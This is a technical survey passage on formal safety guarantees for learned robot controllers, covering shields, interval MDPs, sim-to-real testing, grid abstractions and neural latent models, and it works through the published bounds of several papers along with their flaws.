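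With few samples, the robust shields sometimes couldn't be built, for example in the slippery variant of Pacman. When they could be built, they met the required safety level, though with few samples they far exceeded it and earned low rewards. As the number of samples increased, their rewards approached those of the shield built with exact probabilities. The shield built on observed frequencies often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently fell below the required safety level.

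The failures occur because small data sets often miss rare events. An action that fails with probability 0.03 shows no failures in 74% of data sets with ten samples, and the shield then treats it as harmless. More data help only gradually. For the robot's fast route, the earlier point estimates give a probability of eventual failure of 0.091, so the shield permits the route without limit. The true probability may be 0.231, which is above the permitted 0.2.

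The measurements can't confirm the guarantee, because each safety rate comes from only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. At 95% confidence, 15 episodes without a violation are consistent with a violation probability of up to 18%. The evidence against the frequency-based shield is stronger, because a few runs are enough to reveal frequent violations.

The Clopper-Pearson intervals in the experiments assume a fixed sample size, so their coverage isn't guaranteed if an engineer adds samples until a shield first exists. The engineer can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or using a confidence sequence. The data also came from a simulator with the same probabilities as the test environment. Collecting such data on a physical robot would mean trying every action in every state without a shield.

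### A new environment every time

The discussion so far has assumed one true system, but a company that sells cleaning robots faces a different floor and a different load in every home. An earlier paper by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), models each environment as a random draw from an unknown population. It uses scenario optimisation, which bounds the risk in an unseen environment from the results in sampled ones.

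In a simple version, the engineer fixes a policy, draws N homes at random, collects transitions in each and learns a separate interval MDP for each. Let J be the policy's lowest worst-case safety probability across these models. If the models are all correct, the formula for failure-free runs applies, with homes in place of runs. After 299 homes, the engineer can be 95% confident that the policy is less safe than J in at most 1% of homes.

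The learned models can also be wrong, so suppose the engineer allows a total probability of 0.01 that any of the 299 is wrong. Then, with 94% confidence, the robot stays safe with probability at least J in at least 99% of homes. If a few unusual homes make J very low, the engineer can leave them out to raise J, but the guarantee then covers a smaller share of homes. With 500 homes, ignoring the five worst raises the limit on the share of homes that fall below J from 0.6% to 2.1%.

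This guarantee covers 99% of homes, whereas a robust MDP covers every environment in its set. It also requires the sampled homes to come from the same population as later customers' homes. If the engineer instead samples simulators with random friction values, the 99% refers to simulators drawn from the friction distribution the engineer chose. If the engineer used the sampled homes to train the policy, the simple formula does not apply.

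### Learning on the real system, starting from a simulator

Domain randomisation, which trains a policy across simulators with random parameters, is common in robotics. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour. Its method adds a penalty to the training cost wherever the simulators' predictions of the next state differ, so the policy learns to avoid those regions. Its guarantee assumes a bound on the Wasserstein distance between each simulator and the real dynamics. The bound matters because comparing simulators can't reveal an error they all share, such as how a robot stops on a slippery floor when none of them models one.

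A robot can also keep learning after deployment. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data. It explores optimistically with a learned probabilistic model, but returns to the cautious policy when a pessimistic prediction requires it. The cautious policy must therefore be good enough on the real system to fall back on. The paper proves that the system stays safe throughout learning and converges to an optimal policy.

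*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) makes no assumptions about the simulator's accuracy. Its method, Dejavu, needs a baseline policy that already runs safely on the real system. A candidate replacement is trained in the simulator, and before it runs on the real system, a test estimates its real safety cost from runs of the baseline. The candidate counts as safe if its expected cost, with later costs weighted less, is at most a limit ℓ.

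The test uses importance sampling. If the baseline brakes with probability 0.5 in some state and the candidate with probability 0.25, a recorded braking action gets weight 0.5, and any cost that follows it is halved. Over a run, the weights of successive actions multiply. The average weighted cost of the baseline's runs then equals the candidate's expected cost. A betting confidence sequence uses the runs to compute an upper bound on that expected cost, and the bound can be compared with ℓ after each batch. A bad simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more data, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

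Dejavu may test candidates indefinitely, so the tests must share one total error probability α. The method divides α into fractions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. When a candidate fails, the next one can be tested on the same recorded runs. When a candidate passes, its share of α is added to the next test. The probability that the system ever deploys an unsafe candidate stays below α if the original baseline is safe.

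This test is for one candidate at a time, so the candidate must be trained and selected without the current baseline's data. This restriction doesn't apply to an uncertainty set.

The weights limit how far a candidate can depart from the baseline. Tangri and Calliess assume that the product of the weights never exceeds a known maximum, and they cut off any larger value. With a maximum of 10 over 500 steps, the candidate can make the recorded actions about 0.5% more likely per step on average. Cutting off larger values lowers the estimated cost, so the candidate can look safer than it is. They bound this bias using the average weight that remains after the cut, which can be estimated from the data and equals 1 if the assumption holds.

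Even a perfect candidate requires a lot of data. Suppose an unsafe step carries a penalty of 1, each step counts 1% less than the one before, and ℓ = 5, which allows about one unsafe step in twenty. With 500-step runs, a maximum weight of 10 and α = 0.05, the first test needs about 1,000 runs without a single unsafe step. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators.

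Since ℓ limits the average cost, it permits very different behaviour. A candidate that is unsafe on every twentieth step has an expected cost of about 5, and so does one that is safe throughout 95% of runs and unsafe at every step of the rest.

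## Reducing continuous systems to interval models

The methods in the last section count how often each next state followed an action. A cart's position is a real number, so the cart almost never returns to exactly the same state, which leaves no repeated transitions to count. Engineers therefore divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state of an interval MDP. This combines the two ways of transferring a proof: a simulation relation links each real state to its cell, and probability intervals cover the uncertainty about movement between cells.

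Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, do this in five steps:

1. Divide a bounded part of the state space into cells, and add one absorbing state for everything outside it.
2. For each cell, list the actions that the real controller can carry out from every point of the cell.
3. For each cell and action, bound the probability of landing in each cell.
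4. Solve the interval MDP for the policy with the highest worst-case probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe cell.
5. At run time, look up the action for the current cell and compute the input that carries it out.

They assume the system follows x′ = Ax + Bu + w with known matrices A and B. The distribution of the noise w can be unknown, but the draws must be independent and the distribution must not change over time or depend on the state. Samples of w can come from recorded runs or a simulator.

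### Actions as target points

In the cart's earlier abstraction, an action was a fixed input, and the cart's next position depended on where it started in the cell. Badings and colleagues instead define an action by a target point d. The controller picks the input that would take the system to d if there were no noise, which for the cart is u = d − 0.8x. The next position is then d + w, so the landing probabilities are the same from every point in the cell.

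An action is available in a cell only if the limiter permits the necessary input at every point of that cell. Suppose the lane has eight cells of width 0.25, with their centres as target points. The cart can aim at 0.625 from anywhere between 0.75 and 1. No action is available between 0.5 and 0.75, because a cart at 0.5 can reach no higher than 0.6, which rules out 0.625, and a cart at 0.75 can reach no lower than 0.4, which rules out 0.375. This cell is therefore a dead end in the model, even though the real cart is easy to control there.

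*Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (Coppola, Peruffo and colleagues, 2024) lets one action aim at several target points. In the example, carts below 0.719 can aim at 0.375 and the others at 0.625, and each probability interval must cover both cases. Like the original method, this one needs the exact dynamics and samples only the noise.

They compared their method with the single-target method on a system with a position and a velocity. With 121 or 225 cells, the single-target method found no actions, while theirs gave a positive probability of reaching the goal from about 62% of the cells. With 484 cells, the share was 61% for the single-target method and 67% for theirs, but their model had 90,896 transitions instead of 22,422 and took 44 seconds instead of 12. These shares are weak evidence of the controllers' quality, because a positive probability can be tiny.

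Systems with fewer inputs than state variables need another adjustment. A drone moving along a line has a position, a velocity and a single thrust input, so one step isn't enough to reach a chosen position and velocity from every state in a cell. Badings and colleagues group two steps into one action, which gives two inputs for two state variables. The model then contains only every second state, so it can't by itself rule out a collision in between.

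### Samples inside a cell and samples that overlap it

With a target point, the engineer simply counts how many of the points d + w fall in each cell. Often the noise-free next state is only known to lie in some set H, either because the action aims at a region or because the model has an error. Each noise sample then shifts the whole set. If H + w lies inside a cell, the system certainly lands there, and if it only overlaps the cell, the system may land there. Therefore

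P(H + w inside the cell) ≤ P(landing in the cell) ≤ P(H + w overlaps the cell).

The engineer counts both kinds of sample and uses a Clopper-Pearson bound to turn the counts into a lower and an upper probability.

Suppose the cart is in the cell from 0.5 to 0.75 and aims at the region from 0.6 to 0.65, which it can reach from anywhere in the cell. The table shows the probability that it lands in the same cell again if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. The sampled intervals are calculated from the expected counts, with each interval allowed a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of missing the true probability.

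| Sources of uncertainty | Probability of landing between 0.5 and 0.75 |
|---|---|
| None (aiming at exactly 0.625) | 0.79 |
| Target region | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Target region and 10,000 noise samples | 0.65 to 0.89 |
| Target region, 10,000 noise samples and a model error of up to 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.97 |

Smaller cells allow smaller target regions, and more samples reduce the sampling error. With only 1,000 samples, the third interval would run from 0.58 to 0.93. Neither change removes the model error, because removing that error requires better knowledge of the dynamics. The model error also limits the benefit of smaller cells. An error of up to 0.05 in either direction makes H at least 0.1 wide, so if the cells are narrower than 0.1, H never fits inside one and every lower bound is zero.

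### Why the controller inherits the guarantee

Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, justify the last step with a probabilistic form of alternating simulation. Let T(x) be the cell that contains x. The relation holds if

1. the model starts in T(x₀), where x₀ is the real starting state;
2. for every x and every action a available in T(x), there is an input u for which the real probabilities of landing in each cell lie within the model's intervals for T(x) and a.

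By condition 2, nature can always choose the real system's probabilities in the interval MDP. The real system therefore succeeds with at least the model's worst-case probability, as with the robust MDPs earlier, and there is no loss per step.

The cart enters a cell at a different point each time, so its landing probabilities can change between visits. The guarantee covers this because the interval model allows different probabilities at each visit.

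To represent the task safely, a cell must also count as part of the goal only if all of it lies in the goal, and as unsafe if any part of it is unsafe. The printed definition in Nazeri and colleagues' paper instead counts every cell that touches the goal as part of it. In their pendulum benchmark, the goal extends slightly past a cell boundary on each side, so a program that followed this definition would make the goal almost twice as wide.

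### Confidence in every interval at once

If each interval misses with probability at most β, the union bound gives an overall confidence of at least

1 − β|S|²|Act|,

where |S| is the number of model states and |Act| the number of actions. There is one interval for each combination of starting cell, action and next cell. With 1,000 cells and 100 actions, that makes 100 million intervals, so 99% confidence requires β = 10⁻¹⁰.

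This is practical because, as in the last section, the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a probability to within 0.01 takes about 26,500 samples for β = 0.01 and 119,000 for β = 10⁻¹⁰. The same noise samples can be reused for every interval. With target points, the intervals don't depend on the starting cell, so there are at most |S||Act| different ones, or 100,000 in this example.

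If the guarantee is too low but might still improve, Badings and colleagues increase the number of samples by a fixed factor and solve the model again. Each round needs its own share of the permitted error, for the reasons given in the last section. Planning for ten rounds makes β ten times smaller, which raises the number of samples by only about 10%.

### Parameters within a known range

In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) allow uncertain parameters in A and B, such as a drone mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. They choose actions using a nominal mass of 1 kg. For each cell, they compute a set containing every error the wrong mass could cause from there, and add it to the target region before counting samples. The parameter error therefore widens the intervals, and the engineer doesn't need a probability distribution for the mass.

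The drone had to reach a position of at least 8 within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. The model had 480 cells and used 20,000 noise samples, and solving it took about three seconds. With the robust method, the success rate in simulations was at least as high as the certified probability from every starting state, even for masses somewhat outside the range. When the uncertainty in the mass was ignored, the simulated rate fell below the certified probability for 6% of starting states with masses at the limits of the range.

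The test supports how the method handles parameters, but it provides little evidence about sampled noise, because the noise was almost zero. It also checks only that the certified probabilities are not too high, so a method that certified a probability of zero everywhere would pass.

The confidence formula in the 2022 paper needs a correction. It allows for only one interval per action and next cell, but the set of parameter errors depends on the starting cell, so the |S|²|Act| formula is correct. For the drone, this makes β about 480 times smaller, which again has little effect because β enters through a logarithm.

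### Dynamics known only through samples

The 2025 method by Nazeri and colleagues handles systems x′ = f(x, u) + w in which f is nonlinear and has no known formula. The engineer needs bounds on how fast f changes with the state, noise-free samples of f and separate samples of w. The procedure for deciding whether an action is available in a cell is as follows:

1. Divide the cell into small boxes.
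2. For each box, look at the sampled inputs that took some point of the cell into the target cell. The bounds on f limit how far the next state can shift if the same input is applied anywhere in the box.
3. Choose the input for which the target cell needs the least enlargement to contain all these next states.
4. Take the largest enlargement over all boxes. If it is below a chosen limit Λ, make the action available and use the enlarged cell as its target region.

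The controller stores one input per box, so step 5 of the overall method is a table lookup. The three benchmarks were a car parking among obstacles, a pendulum, and an oscillator with nonlinear damping. The results table gives the certified probability of reaching the goal safely from one starting state, with no time limit.

| Benchmark | Model states | Transitions | Time to build | Certified, 1,000 noise samples | Certified, 10,000 noise samples |
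|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,602 | 452,574 | 24 min | 0.016 | 0.572 |
| Pendulum | 322 | 108,193 | 10 min | 0.343 | 0.761 |
| Oscillator | 1,602 | 669,727 | 55 min | 0.225 | 0.471 |

Solving the finished models took at most about six seconds. The older sampling bounds gave lower guarantees, such as 0.490 for the car with 10,000 samples. When Λ didn't allow any enlargement, the car's guarantee fell to 0.224 and the other two fell to zero. Nazeri and colleagues plot a few simulated runs but report no simulated success rates, so it's unclear how much of the gap between 0.572 and 1 is real risk and how much comes from the method being conservative.

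With 10,000 samples, the car's intervals for cells that no noise sample reached still extend up to about 0.0017. The published models have only about 25 transitions per action, so they can't list all these cells separately. Sending the leftover probability to the absorbing state would keep the guarantee valid, but dropping it would not. Nazeri and colleagues mention that fewer samples make the absorbing state more likely, which suggests that they sent it there.

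Noise-free samples are the hardest requirement to meet outside a simulator, because every measurement of a physical machine includes the machine's noise. The car benchmark alone used about 11.5 million noise-free samples.

### Abstractions from Gaussian-process regression

Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, learn the dynamics from noisy measurements instead. Their system has finitely many actions and no process noise, so each state and action leads to one next state. For each action, Gaussian-process regression gives a prediction and an error bound, which fails with probability at most δ over the measurement noise. They apply the prediction to a whole cell and compare the result with each possible next cell:

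- if the predicted set lies inside the next cell by more than the error bound, the interval is [1 − δ, 1];
- if it lies outside by more than the error bound, the interval is [0, δ];
- if it crosses the boundary, the interval is [0, 1], however accurate the regression is.

For systems with several state variables, the intervals combine the δ values of all the variables. Solving the interval MDP classifies each starting cell as satisfying the specification, violating it or undecided.

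Putting δ into the transitions mixes confidence with probability. With δ = 0.01, a model that needs 100 correct transitions guarantees a success probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. This loss shouldn't build up, because δ concerns the training data, which are the same at every step. Since the regression bound holds for all states at once, the engineer could treat it as certain when building the model and include its failure probability in the overall confidence instead.

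The regression bound assumes that each component of the dynamics belongs to the kernel's function space and has a norm of at most B, as in the work of Hashimoto and colleagues. With the usual squared exponential kernel, this assumption fails for a function that has a kink, such as a robot's motion when its foot hits the ground, because the space contains only very smooth functions. Jackson and colleagues call the assumption "not overly restrictive" because functions in the space can approximate any continuous function. But as the approximations get closer to a function with a kink, their norms grow without limit, so no finite B covers them all.

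They also give a formula for B, which would remove the need to guess it:

B = (largest value of |f|) / √(smallest value of the kernel).

The formula is wrong. A function of limited height can oscillate as fast as one likes, and its norm then grows without limit. For example, take the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) on the interval from −1 to 1 and the function

f(x) = (x⁴ − 6x² + 3) exp(−x²/2).

Its largest absolute value is 3, so the formula gives B = 3e ≈ 8.2. But its norm is √105 ≈ 10.2, so a certificate that relies on the formula may be invalid.

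### How the number of cells grows

All these methods divide the state space into a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 20 cells along each axis, there are 400 cells for two variables, 8,000 for three and about 10 trillion for ten. The number of transitions per action also grows. If noise can carry the system to five cells along each axis, an action can lead to any of 25 cells with two variables and any of 3,125 with five.

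The largest system in the 2022 paper by Badings and colleagues is a five-room building, with a room temperature and a radiator temperature for each room. With 375 cells per room, even a two-room version ran out of memory, so they built a separate model for each room and treated the heat from neighbouring rooms as a disturbance. This disturbance is bounded because rooms within the permitted temperature range differ by at most 5 degrees. The work then grows in proportion to the number of rooms. The finest model of one room had 7,003 states and 82 million transitions and took eight minutes.

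The separate guarantees are weaker when combined. Each one assumes that the other rooms stay in range, so the failure probabilities add up. If every room stays in range with a certified probability of 0.99, the guarantee for the whole building is 0.95. The method also relies on the parts affecting each other only weakly. A robot arm with strongly coupled joints would need such large disturbance sets that the intervals would be of little use.

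Badings and colleagues reduce the computation needed to solve large models by merging cells with similar guarantees and giving each merged cell the lowest of those guarantees. This helped them handle models with hundreds of millions of transitions, but their method still needs a grid. The 2025 method also needs one, and its benchmarks all have two state variables. Nazeri and colleagues say it scales only to systems with few state variables because constructing the model takes so much data. They suggest exploiting structure in the dynamics, as the building model does, and combining the abstraction with a learning method.

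## Neural latent models and guarantees for one policy

Grids are impractical when the state is a camera image. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Atari games, where each image has 33,600 pixel values, although the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play Pong. It trains a neural network, the encoder, to compress each state into a short list of numbers, the latent state, instead of dividing the states into cells in advance. Other networks predict the next latent state and the reward.

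A policy that takes only the latent state as input can run in both the environment and the model. The question is how much its value can differ between the two.

### The simulation lemma

An encoder φ maps each state s to a latent state φ(s). Gelada and colleagues measure two errors at each state and action. The reward loss is the difference between the true and the predicted reward. The transition loss is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the encoded true next state and the model's predicted distribution over latent states. If there are finitely many latent states, all at distance 1 from each other, this is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set.

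Let L_R and L_P be the averages of these losses over the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run. The simulation lemma turns them into a bound on the policy's value. In both systems, the value of a state is its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, where γ < 1 is the discount factor. Let V be the value in the environment and V̄ the value in the model. The gap V(s) − V̄(φ(s)) then has three parts:

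1. the reward error at s;
2. γ times the expected gap at the true next state s′;
3. γ times the difference between the expected V̄ at φ(s′) and the expected V̄ at the next state the model predicts.

The third part is at most γK times the transition loss, if V̄ changes by at most K per unit of distance. Now average the size of the gap over the states the policy visits in the long run, and call the result D. The next state s′ has the same long-run distribution as s, so D appears on both sides:

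D ≤ L_R + γK·L_P + γD, and therefore D ≤ (L_R + γK·L_P)/(1 − γ).

For safety, the value is a discounted failure probability, in which a failure after t steps counts as γ^t. If the encoder preserves which states are failures, the reward loss is zero and K = 1, so D ≤ γL_P/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of L_P is 99, so an average loss of 0.001 allows a difference of about 0.1. The error at each step adds up, as with the (ε, δ)-relations, but here over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

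### A distance between states

An encoder has to merge states, and merging is harmless if the states are bisimilar, meaning they behave exactly alike. In the game Asteroids, two images that differ only in the colour of the asteroids are bisimilar. Bisimulation is all-or-nothing, so two states that differ slightly in one probability are treated the same as any other pair that isn't bisimilar.

A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance d. For a fixed policy and the single label "failed", d is 1 between a failed state and any other. Two states with the same label have the distance

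d(s₁, s₂) = γ · W_d(P(s₁), P(s₂)),

where P(s) is the distribution of the next state and W_d is the Wasserstein distance with d itself as the cost of moving probability. The definition refers to itself, but starting from d = 0 and applying it repeatedly converges to a unique answer, because each round shrinks the remaining error by the factor γ.

Suppose the cart leaves its lane at the next step with probability 0.1 from one position and 0.2 from another, and otherwise stays safe forever. We can turn one distribution into the other by moving 0.1 of the probability over a distance of 1, so with γ = 0.99 the two positions are 0.099 apart. Their discounted failure probabilities also differ by 0.099. In general, the discounted failure probabilities of two states differ by at most the distance between the states.

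Gelada and colleagues proved that when worst-case losses are small, states with nearby encodings are also close in a bisimulation metric based on rewards. Nobody can measure a worst-case loss over states that never appear in the data, and Gelada and colleagues only speculated that average losses would give a similar result.

### Distilling a policy into a finite model

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, proved such a result for average losses and built a method on it. Their latent states are strings of bits, so the model is a finite MDP that standard solvers can check. The method has five steps:

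1. Train a policy with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.
2. Run it and use the recorded transitions to train an autoencoder, which compresses states into bits and reconstructs them. Some bits are copies of known labels such as "failed", so the encoder cannot mislabel a failure.
3. Along with the autoencoder, train the model's transition probabilities and a distilled policy, which imitates the original but receives only the bits.
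4. Run the distilled policy in the environment to estimate the losses.
5. Compute the distilled policy's failure probability in the finite model.

The guarantee covers the distilled policy, not the original one. Two policies can earn similar rewards and still act differently in a rare emergency.

The first version used a variational autoencoder, which tends to collapse by mapping almost every state to the same few latent states. It also trained on a substitute for the transition loss. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) put the transition loss itself into the training objective. They observed no collapse, and distillation was up to ten times faster.

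To estimate the transition loss in step 4, the method records the probability that the model gave to each latent state that actually came next, and averages one minus this probability over T steps. The estimate is within ε of its long-run value with confidence 1 − δ if

T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²).

For the published settings, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, the formula requires about 33,400 steps, regardless of how many latent states the model has. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent samples, but successive steps of a run are not independent. For example, if a robot spends its first 50,000 steps in one room, those steps provide no information about the model's errors in the next room. Justifying the stated confidence therefore requires either samples from many separate runs or a bound that accounts for how slowly the robot moves between regions.

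### What the measured losses guarantee

Delgrange and colleagues tested the 2023 method on five standard control problems with two to eight state variables. The last column of the table shows the safety bound from the simulation lemma, computed from their measured losses with γ = 0.99.

| Problem | Latent states | Transition loss | Discounted failure probability in the model | Bound on the average error |
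|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so none of these bounds is informative. A bound of 0.05 would require a transition loss of about 0.0005, 260 times smaller than the lowest in the table. The 2021 paper reports losses mostly between 0.2 and 0.6 and describes them as upper bounds on the difference between model and environment, but the bound in its theorem also includes the factor γ/(1 − γ).

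The models may be much more accurate than the estimated losses indicate because, as Delgrange and colleagues point out, the estimate is only an upper bound on the true loss. If the next latent state is one of two with equal probability, and the model predicts those probabilities exactly, the true loss is zero but the estimate is 0.5, because the model gave only half of its probability to the state that occurred. An estimate of 0.0005 is therefore possible only if the next latent state is almost perfectly predictable. Measuring the true loss would require restarting from exactly the same state many times, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

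The 33,400 steps that the method uses to estimate the loss could also test the policy directly. If an episode lasts 200 steps, they make 167 episodes. If none of these ends in failure, the rule for failure-free runs bounds the failure probability per episode at about 3% with the same 99.5% confidence, without any model. A latent model with a small loss would still be useful, because the engineer could check many properties of the policy without new runs.

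### A ramp that the policy rarely uses

The lemma bounds an average over the states that one policy visits. Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor and steps onto a ramp once in 10,000 steps. The model predicts that the robot always crosses the ramp safely, but in reality it always falls, and someone puts it back in the corridor. The model's other predictions are all exact. The transition loss is 1 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere, so L_P = 0.0001 and the bound is 0.0099. For a robot in the corridor, the true discounted failure probability is 0.0097, while the model gives 0, so the bound is correct and almost tight.

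Now an engineer searches the model for a faster policy and finds one that always takes the ramp as a shortcut. The failure probability in the model is still 0, but the robot falls on its first trip. The robot now spends about a third of its steps on the ramp, so L_P is about 1/3 and the bound rises to 33. The engineer can discover this only by measuring the loss again, which means sending the robot onto the ramp. Searching for the best policy in a model makes such cases more likely, because the search favours states where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

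Gelada and colleagues mention in a footnote that the model's values may be wrong in states the policy rarely visits. The bound for a single state is the average bound divided by the share of time the policy spends there, which gives 99 for the ramp. The same problem arises for the starting state. If every episode begins in the same state and lasts 200 steps, the policy spends 1/200 of its time there, so the bound for that state is 200 times the average bound.

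Discounting also understates the risk. Under the original policy, the robot has a 63% chance of falling at least once in 10,000 steps, but the discounted failure probability is below 1% because, with γ = 0.99, a fall after 500 steps has a weight below 0.01.

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) covers combining policies, where the dependence on visited states matters again. When one policy hands over to another, the second starts wherever the first stopped. Losses measured while the second policy ran alone may not apply to those states.

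### Covering every state in a latent cell

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) also fix the controller in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, but their certificate covers every state that the encoder maps into a certified latent cell, including states the controller rarely visits. The real system is deterministic, with unknown dynamics x′ = f(x) that include the controller. The task is to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles.

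Compression can make a deterministic system look uncertain. In an example from Reed and colleagues, the state (x, y) moves to (x + y, 0.1x − y) and the encoder keeps only z = x + y. The next value of z is 1.1x, which z alone doesn't determine. They therefore let each latent state have a set of successors. They add an unobserved coordinate c that selects one successor, learn the next latent state from z and c by Gaussian process regression, and allow every value of c. Losing information in the encoder adds transitions, as larger cells do in a grid, but doesn't reduce any probability.

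The encoder must also place the goal and the obstacles correctly in the latent space. Reed and colleagues draw random points from an obstacle, encode them, take the smallest convex set that contains the encoded points and expand it by a margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expanded set is supposed to contain the encoding of every point of the obstacle. For the goal, they remove every latent region where the encoder might place a state from outside the goal. The decoder helps with training, but the proof doesn't rely on it.

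The final model is a finite transition system on latent cells. If every path from a cell reaches the goal safely, so does the real system from every state in that cell.

### One step or the whole run

The formal definition of this relation requires that, at each time step when the real system is in an obstacle, the matching latent cell counts as unsafe with probability at least 1 − δ. If a new error could occur at every step, the failure probabilities would add up, and with δ = 10⁻⁵ a 10,000-step run could fail with a probability of almost 10%. The main theorem is nevertheless stated with a confidence of 1 − δ for the whole trajectory.

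The construction supports the theorem's stronger version. The only random part is the sample of points used to place the regions, and Reed and colleagues draw it once, before the verification. If the expanded set contains the whole encoded obstacle, the latent cell is correct at every step of every run, so the confidence doesn't fall with time. The stated confidence needs only a small correction, to 1 − 3δ by the union bound, because the domain, the obstacles and the goal can each be misplaced with probability δ.

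A larger problem is that the formula can give too small a margin. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 in 26 dimensions and the encoder keeps two of the coordinates, so the encoded region is a disc of radius 1. For 500,000 samples and δ = 0.0001, the formula gives a margin of 0.00016. But the two kept coordinates of a random point in the ball are rarely large. With probability 99.98%, all the encoded samples are within 0.9 of the centre, so the margin would have to be at least 0.1 to cover the disc.

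Like the bound of Jackson and colleagues, the regression bound also needs a limit on the norm of the dynamics, and δ doesn't include the chance that this limit is wrong. A Lipschitz constant isn't enough to compute the limit for the squared exponential kernel that Reed and colleagues use, although they write that it is. For example, the function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its kink means it has no finite norm under this kernel.

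### Twenty-six variables, two dimensions

In their largest test, a neural network steers a simulated robot around obstacles using 24 distance readings. These readings and the robot's position make up a state of 26 variables, which the encoder compresses to two. Building the finite model took about 1.7 hours on average, and the method certified 48% of the latent space.

The robot moves in a plane, though, and its position determines all 24 readings as long as the obstacles don't move. The test therefore shows that the encoder can discard redundant measurements, which is valuable for robots with many sensors. It doesn't show that two latent variables could describe a machine with 26 independent variables, such as a humanoid with many joints. The redundancy also makes the faulty margin less worrying here, because Reed and colleagues sampled only combinations of position and readings that can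 occur together, and 500,000 points cover such a two-dimensional set densely. The distance readings jump when an obstacle's edge comes into view, which conflicts with the smoothness assumption. Reed and colleagues acknowledge the jumps and argue that the extra coordinate c makes the learned function continuous, but the kernel requires much more than continuity.

In another test, the state had six variables, three of which were functions of the others. Without obstacles, the method certified the entire latent space, whereas a grid over the original six variables had certified only states already in the goal after 51 minutes. With one obstacle, the certified share fell to 47%. About 60% of the simulated runs from cells labeled "can never succeed" avoided the obstacle and reached the goal, so that verdict was unreliable in this test. The error is conservative, because the method deliberately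 makes obstacles too large.

### Larger world models

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites both papers by Delgrange and colleagues. Extending their bounds to far larger models would be difficult. The largest finite model in their table has 14 bits per latent state. A model with 1,000 bits would have about 10³⁰¹ latent states, more than any solver could list. An engineer could instead estimate the failure probability by simulating the model many times, and estimating the transition loss would take no more steps than it does for a smaller model.

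The loss itself would be the obstacle, because it depends on the probability that the model gives to the exact string of bits that comes next. If the model predicts each of 1,000 bits independently and gives the correct value a probability of 99.9%, the whole string gets a probability of only 0.37, and the loss is 0.63. Reducing the loss to 0.0005 would require an error of about one in two million per bit. Most of those bits may describe details irrelevant to safety, such as the texture of a wall, but total variation penalizes an error in the texture as much as a missed pedestrian. A bisimulation metric would ignore the texture, but computing it exactly for a continuous environment is intractable, which is why Delgrange and colleagues bound it through the losses.

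## Perception, changing environments and open-world models

Almost every controller described so far chooses its input from the true state. A position sensor that is off by at most 0.02 is easy to handle, because a simulation relation can pair each position with every cell the sensor might report. A neural network that estimates the state from a camera image can make much larger errors that no small bound covers.

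Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, extend shielding to agents with imperfect perception. One of their examples is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line while taxiing. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the controller receives an observation instead of the state. State s produces observation o with probability Z(o | s). Scarbro and Mangal assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly and learn only Z.

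The engineer collects labelled images for each state and counts how often the network gives each output. The engineer then computes a Clopper-Pearson interval around each frequency, dividing the permitted error among the intervals so that they contain all the true probabilities at once with confidence λ.

### A set of beliefs

The controller keeps a belief, which assigns each state a probability given the actions and observations so far. It updates the belief with Bayes' rule after each observation. Since the engineer knows each probability in Z only to within an interval, many beliefs are compatible with the same history, and the shield has to allow for all of them.

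In Scarbro and Mangal's example there are two states, the system never moves between them, and the probability of state 1 is currently between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the shield requires a probability of at least 0.6, the shield blocks the action. A shield that used the midpoint of every interval would compute 0.73 and permit it.

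With more states and steps, the exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to compute. The shield therefore keeps a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability and updates them by linear programming. The bounds also allow some beliefs outside the exact set, which can only make the shield block more actions.

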